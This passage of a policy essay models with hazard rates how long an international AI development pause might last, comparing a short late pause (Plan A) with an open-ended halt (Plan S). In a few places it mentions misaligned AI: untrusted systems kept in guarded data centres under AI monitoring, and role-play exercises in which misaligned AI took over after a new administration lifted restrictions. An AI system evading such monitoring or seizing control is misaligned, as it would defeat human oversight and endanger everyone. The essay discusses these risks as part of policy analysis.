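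Plan A looks poor if all that matters is how long the pause lasts. At an annual hazard of 0.069, a deal signed in 2029 has a 66% chance of lasting until 2035, when the five-year pause begins. The pause could also end early, so its expected length as of 2029 is 2.8 years. An open-ended halt that began in 2029 would last 14.4 years on average, about five times as long.

### Finishing the safety work before the deal fails

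AI 2040 prefers Plan A because it expects a year of pause with AI at the level of top human experts to achieve far more than a year with weaker systems. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers without AI help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably share human aims. A billion honest AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might solve it in a few years.

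If safety work takes T years from the start of the deal and the hazard is h, the chance of finishing before the deal collapses is e^(−hT). For Plan A, T is 11 years if the five-year pause is long enough, so at 0.069 the chance is 47%. Plan S has better odds only if

hazard under Plan S × years of work under Plan S < hazard under Plan A × years of work under Plan A

With equal hazards, Plan S is better only if researchers could finish in under 11 years without more capable AI. If the hazard under Plan S were 0.04, about START's rate, they could take 19 years and have the same odds as under Plan A, and at 0.02 they could take 38 years.

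AI 2040 gives a similar account of when to choose each plan. It would favour Plan S if the deal were stable and if building more capable AI early on either did little for safety or created risks that outweighed the help. Someone can therefore accept its forecast of how long deals last and still prefer Plan S.

Early scaling could go wrong. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system they wrongly think is safe, probably in the deal's first years. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the plan must rely on AI systems that may not be fully trustworthy to make later ones trustworthy. In the meantime, the plan would keep them in guarded data centres, with other AI systems watching them. If, for illustration, there is a 15% chance that early scaling goes badly wrong before the work is finished, Plan A's odds fall from 47% to 40%. Researchers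 under Plan S would then have about 13 years to match those odds.

The late pause may also be harder to keep. By 2035 AI systems could do much of the research that inspectors were trying to prevent. If the hazard rose from 0.069 to 0.2 when the five-year pause began, the chance of reaching 2040 would fall from 47% to 24%. But AI 2040 also expects some help from AI, which it hopes will produce better monitoring and reliable lie detectors that make secret projects easier to find. In a comment on its announcement, the AI Futures Project put the chance of such lie detectors in a world like Plan A's at about two in three.

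Secret projects are a separate reason to prefer Plan A. Astral Codex Ten reports that a country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Open projects can stay ahead of a hidden one under Plan A because they keep advancing, whereas Plan S halts them and gives the hidden project more time to overtake them. Plan S may therefore become more dangerous the longer it lasts, even if both governments publicly comply.

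### What happens if the deal fails

Both plans also have to account for the chips that companies build while the deal holds. Kokotajlo says that developers who resumed racing after Plan A collapsed might have ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would have had without a deal.

Plan A's remedy is to destroy the chips built since the deal began. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or each could build its new data centres where the other could easily reach them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Friedman thinks this would be unstable, because valuable data centres that a rival could destroy might tempt one side to strike first or act on a false alarm. Kokotajlo expects a collapse of the deal to be messy but no worse than never having made it, because researchers would have learned more about AI in the meantime.

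The researcher Tom Davidson suggests banning new data centres while letting algorithms improve, so that developers would need time to build more computing power if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo finds the idea reasonable but prefers to let chips accumulate, because governments can destroy chips but not algorithms.

Plan S has the same problem if chip factories keep running. One commenter on the announcement argues that several more decades of chip progress could make AI development so fast after the halt that the halt would do more harm than good.

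### When the length demanded changes the odds

So far the hazard has stayed the same whatever length the parties agree on. But a longer demand could make a pause more fragile, harder to get adopted, or more durable. The next table takes each possibility separately, using invented rates. L is the nominal length in years:

- **More fragile:** the hazard is 0.1 + 0.02L a year, so a five-year pause has a hazard of 0.2 and a twenty-year pause 0.5.
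- **Harder to adopt:** the hazard is always 0.2, but the chance of adoption is e^(−0.1L). The figures are expected held time multiplied by that chance.
- **More durable:** the hazard is 0.2 − 0.005L a year, for pauses of up to thirty years.

| Nominal length | More fragile | Harder to adopt | More durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 years | 3.16 | 1.92 | 3.33 |
| 7 years | 3.39 | 1.87 | 4.15 |
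| 10 years | 3.17 | 1.59 | 5.18 |
| 20 years | 2.00 | 0.66 | 8.65 |
| 30 years | 1.43 | 0.25 | 15.5 |

All entries are in years. The first two columns each have a best pause length, and asking for a longer pause than that reduces the delay. The third column has no best length within the range shown.

### Longer pauses that are more fragile

In the "more fragile" case, a pause lasts longest on average, about 3.4 years, when the parties ask for about seven. On average, a ten-year pause lasts no longer than a five-year one, and a twenty-year pause lasts only two years.

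The peak comes where the time gained at the end equals the time lost earlier. Extending a five-year pause to six years adds about four months at the end, but it also raises the hazard from 0.2 to 0.22, which takes away about two months. Extending a ten-year pause to eleven years adds only about two weeks at the end and still takes away about two months.

A twenty-year pause would tempt governments to cheat early. It would also span five American presidential terms, and any new president might reject a predecessor's deal. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with the two countries interested in a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without opening up the research, and safety work made little progress for a couple of years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned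 AI eventually took over.

These were games, so we can't use them to estimate the hazard. They suggest that a pause with few visible results is vulnerable when power changes hands, which has more chances to happen during a longer pause. That alone makes the hazard persist for longer. It produces a peak only if the planned length also makes the parties more likely to leave in the early years.

The best length also depends on how much each extra year adds to the hazard. If each year added 0.005 instead of 0.02, the best length would be about 13 years, and the pause would hold for 5.4 years on average. Nobody has measured this number, so a negotiator would have to estimate it from how the other side reacted to longer terms.

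### Longer pauses that are harder to adopt

If longer demands are less likely to succeed, the best demand is the one with the highest product of adoption and expected held time. When the chance of adoption falls as e^(−aL), that length is

L* = ln(1 + h/a) / h

With a = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the best demand is 5.5 years. It yields 1.92 years on average, including cases where no pause begins. Any demand between 4 and 7.5 years yields at least 95% of that average.

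The formula assumes that a very short pause would certainly be adopted, which is far too optimistic. But if governments are only a tenth as likely to agree at every length, the best length stays the same and the expected yield drops to about ten weeks. The best length depends on how much the odds of adoption fall as the proposed pause gets longer, so the low odds that AI 2040 gives are not by themselves a reason to ask for a shorter one.

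A more durable pause justifies a longer demand. If the hazard of collapse were 0.069, the best demand would rise to 7.6 years. With no risk of collapse, it would still be only ten years, because longer demands are less likely to be adopted.

Comparing two particular pause lengths doesn't require a formula for adoption. At a hazard of 0.069, a twenty-year pause has a higher expected yield than a five-year pause if governments are at least 39% as likely to accept it. For an open-ended halt, the threshold is 29%. These comparisons count each year equally, so they don't settle the choice between Plan A and Plan S.

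Campaigners could also ask again after a refusal. Suppose they ask for twenty years first and fall back on five if governments refuse, with the adoption odds above and a hazard of 0.2. If asking for twenty years doesn't reduce the chance of getting five, this yields 2.15 years on average, compared with 1.92 for asking for five at the outset. Asking for twenty first stops being worthwhile if it has more than about a 16% chance of ending talks that would otherwise have continued.

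Kokotajlo now thinks that, to make adoption more likely, the United States should regulate its own developers first and then ask China to do the same. Chinese officials would be more likely to take the request seriously from a government that had already accepted the drawbacks of regulation. Kokotajlo regrets that the AI Futures Project's scenario begins with the international deal instead.

### Longer pauses that are more durable

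A company that expects a two-year pause will keep its research team together and stock up on chips. If it expects twenty years, it may move its staff to other products and stop investing in larger data centres. Fewer people would then gain from an early restart, so the longer commitment could be less likely to end in any given year, including the first. The whaling ban may have become more durable with age, whereas this effect depends on what people expect when the pause begins. A short pause that governments keep renewing might therefore not produce it.

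In the "more durable" column, lengthening the pause from ten years to twenty adds three and a half years of expected held time, compared with seven months at a constant hazard of 0.2. But the commitment has to be believable. If companies think a twenty-year pause will collapse in three years, they will prepare to restart then, and the hazard won't fall.

A longer pause can still be a worse demand if it is less likely to be adopted. If the hazard falls with length L as in the third column, but the chance of adoption also falls as e^(−0.1L), the best length to demand is only about six and a half years. A thirty-year pause would hold for 15.5 years on average if it started, but it would have only a 5% chance of starting.

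Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed making a restart physically slow by destroying much of the existing stock of AI chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines inside those factories. If the deal then failed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again. China began trying to make its own version of the most advanced chip-printing machine in about 2019, according to a third commenter, and by 2025 the effort had produced a prototype but no working chips. That gives some support to the lower end of the range, although countries that had built such factories before might rebuild them faster.

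If that estimate is right, most of the delay comes from the dismantling. A ten-year pause with a hazard of 0.2 lasts 4.3 years on average, and 10 to 20 years of rebuilding brings the effective delay to roughly 14 to 24 years. Doubling the pause's nominal length would add only seven months. But dismantling would require governments to accept a large economic loss at the start, which would probably make the deal harder to adopt.

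The AI Futures Project replied that this version of Plan S might be as good as Plan A or better. It worried about a secret project with about 100,000 chips, which would matter much more if most other chips had been destroyed. The commenter thought spies would probably find such a project, and that its chips would mostly wear out after about five years.

### The case for a halt with no end date

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's view that people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. Some supporters of a longer halt are less willing to assume that superintelligence will arrive soon after the first deal fails, or that researchers can make it safe on a schedule.

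In November 2025, researchers proposed an international agreement that would last until AI development could proceed safely, with no fixed end date. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The researchers think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that further progress in AI could weaken it. On this view, starting early matters as much as the length of the halt, because a halt that begins in 2035 would have to control much more powerful technology.

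Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a pause that ends before researchers have a fundamentally better method only postpones the disaster, though each year of delay still has value because people are alive during it. Plan A's slow climb to top-expert AI would then be more dangerous than helpful, and the greater productivity of its five-year pause would be irrelevant.

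The case for an open-ended halt is also stronger if researchers need a long time. If they need thirty years, an open-ended halt with a hazard of 0.069 has a 12.5% chance of lasting long enough, while a twenty-year pause has no chance. Someone convinced that every shorter plan ends in extinction would reasonably choose the halt despite its low chance of lasting.

Some supporters want the extra time for something other than alignment research. In the discussion of the announcement, one proposed using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Someone from the scenario's side replied that a large increase across the whole population would take at least forty years, even if everything went quickly. At a hazard of 0.069 per year, a halt has a 6% chance of lasting that long. An even chance would require a hazard of 0.017 or lower.

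Others hope that the world will improve during a halt. The commenter who suggested dismantling the chip industry thought relations between the great powers could improve over a century as those between France and Germany have since 1926. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting a century, its risk of collapse would have to be about 0.007 a year, a tenth of the rate implied by the authors' ten-year median. But if relations improved steadily, even a halt that collapsed early might leave the great powers better able to negotiate a second deal.

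There are also intermediate plans. A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, preferred either a Plan S that aimed for more than 25 years or a version of Plan A that slowed progress mainly by restricting chips. The staff member estimated that this version of Plan A might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### Whether the two countries could agree at all

Most of this discussion assumes that the American and Chinese governments would both accept a pause of some length. Friedman doubts that they would both accept Plan A. It would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which would make it attractive to Beijing but hard for Washington to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would have the opposite problem. Even if inspectors can tell whether a country is complying, it may no longer have a reason to comply after its leaders,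 technology and relative power have changed.

Mowshowitz discusses two other critics who make a similar objection. Both expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it behind the United States, and one also expects Washington to insist on staying ahead. If both governments hold to those positions, a pause of any length has almost no chance of being adopted, so asking for five years instead of twenty won't help.

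Plan S could meet the same resistance. If it set one limit for everyone at the current American level, Chinese developers could catch up while American developers were held in place. If it instead held each country at its own current level, China would have to accept being behind for as long as the halt lasted. A longer halt would make it harder to persuade China to accept this second version, which is one reason the chance of adoption could fall as the proposed halt gets longer.

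The interests of a country also differ from those of its leaders. Friedman argues that the Chinese Communist Party might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems it controls to stronger ones that exposed its research to foreigners. In the United States, Congress, the courts and private companies could obstruct a deal that a president wanted. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, withdrawal periods, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. These would restrain AI less at first, but they might be easier to adopt and give both sides some evidence about whether a larger agreement would hold.

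Mowshowitz agrees that finding terms would be difficult, but notes that peace agreements often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed them. During the Covid pandemic, governments also accepted lockdowns and enormous cash payments that few people would have predicted months earlier. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that officials in Washington know what is politically possible today but are poor judges of what will be possible once AI has changed the situation. A crisis could make a twenty-year pause acceptable to governments that had recently refused a five-year one. It could equally lead them to sign in a panic and withdraw when the fear passed, so the same crisis might make a pause both more likely to be adopted and more likely to end early.
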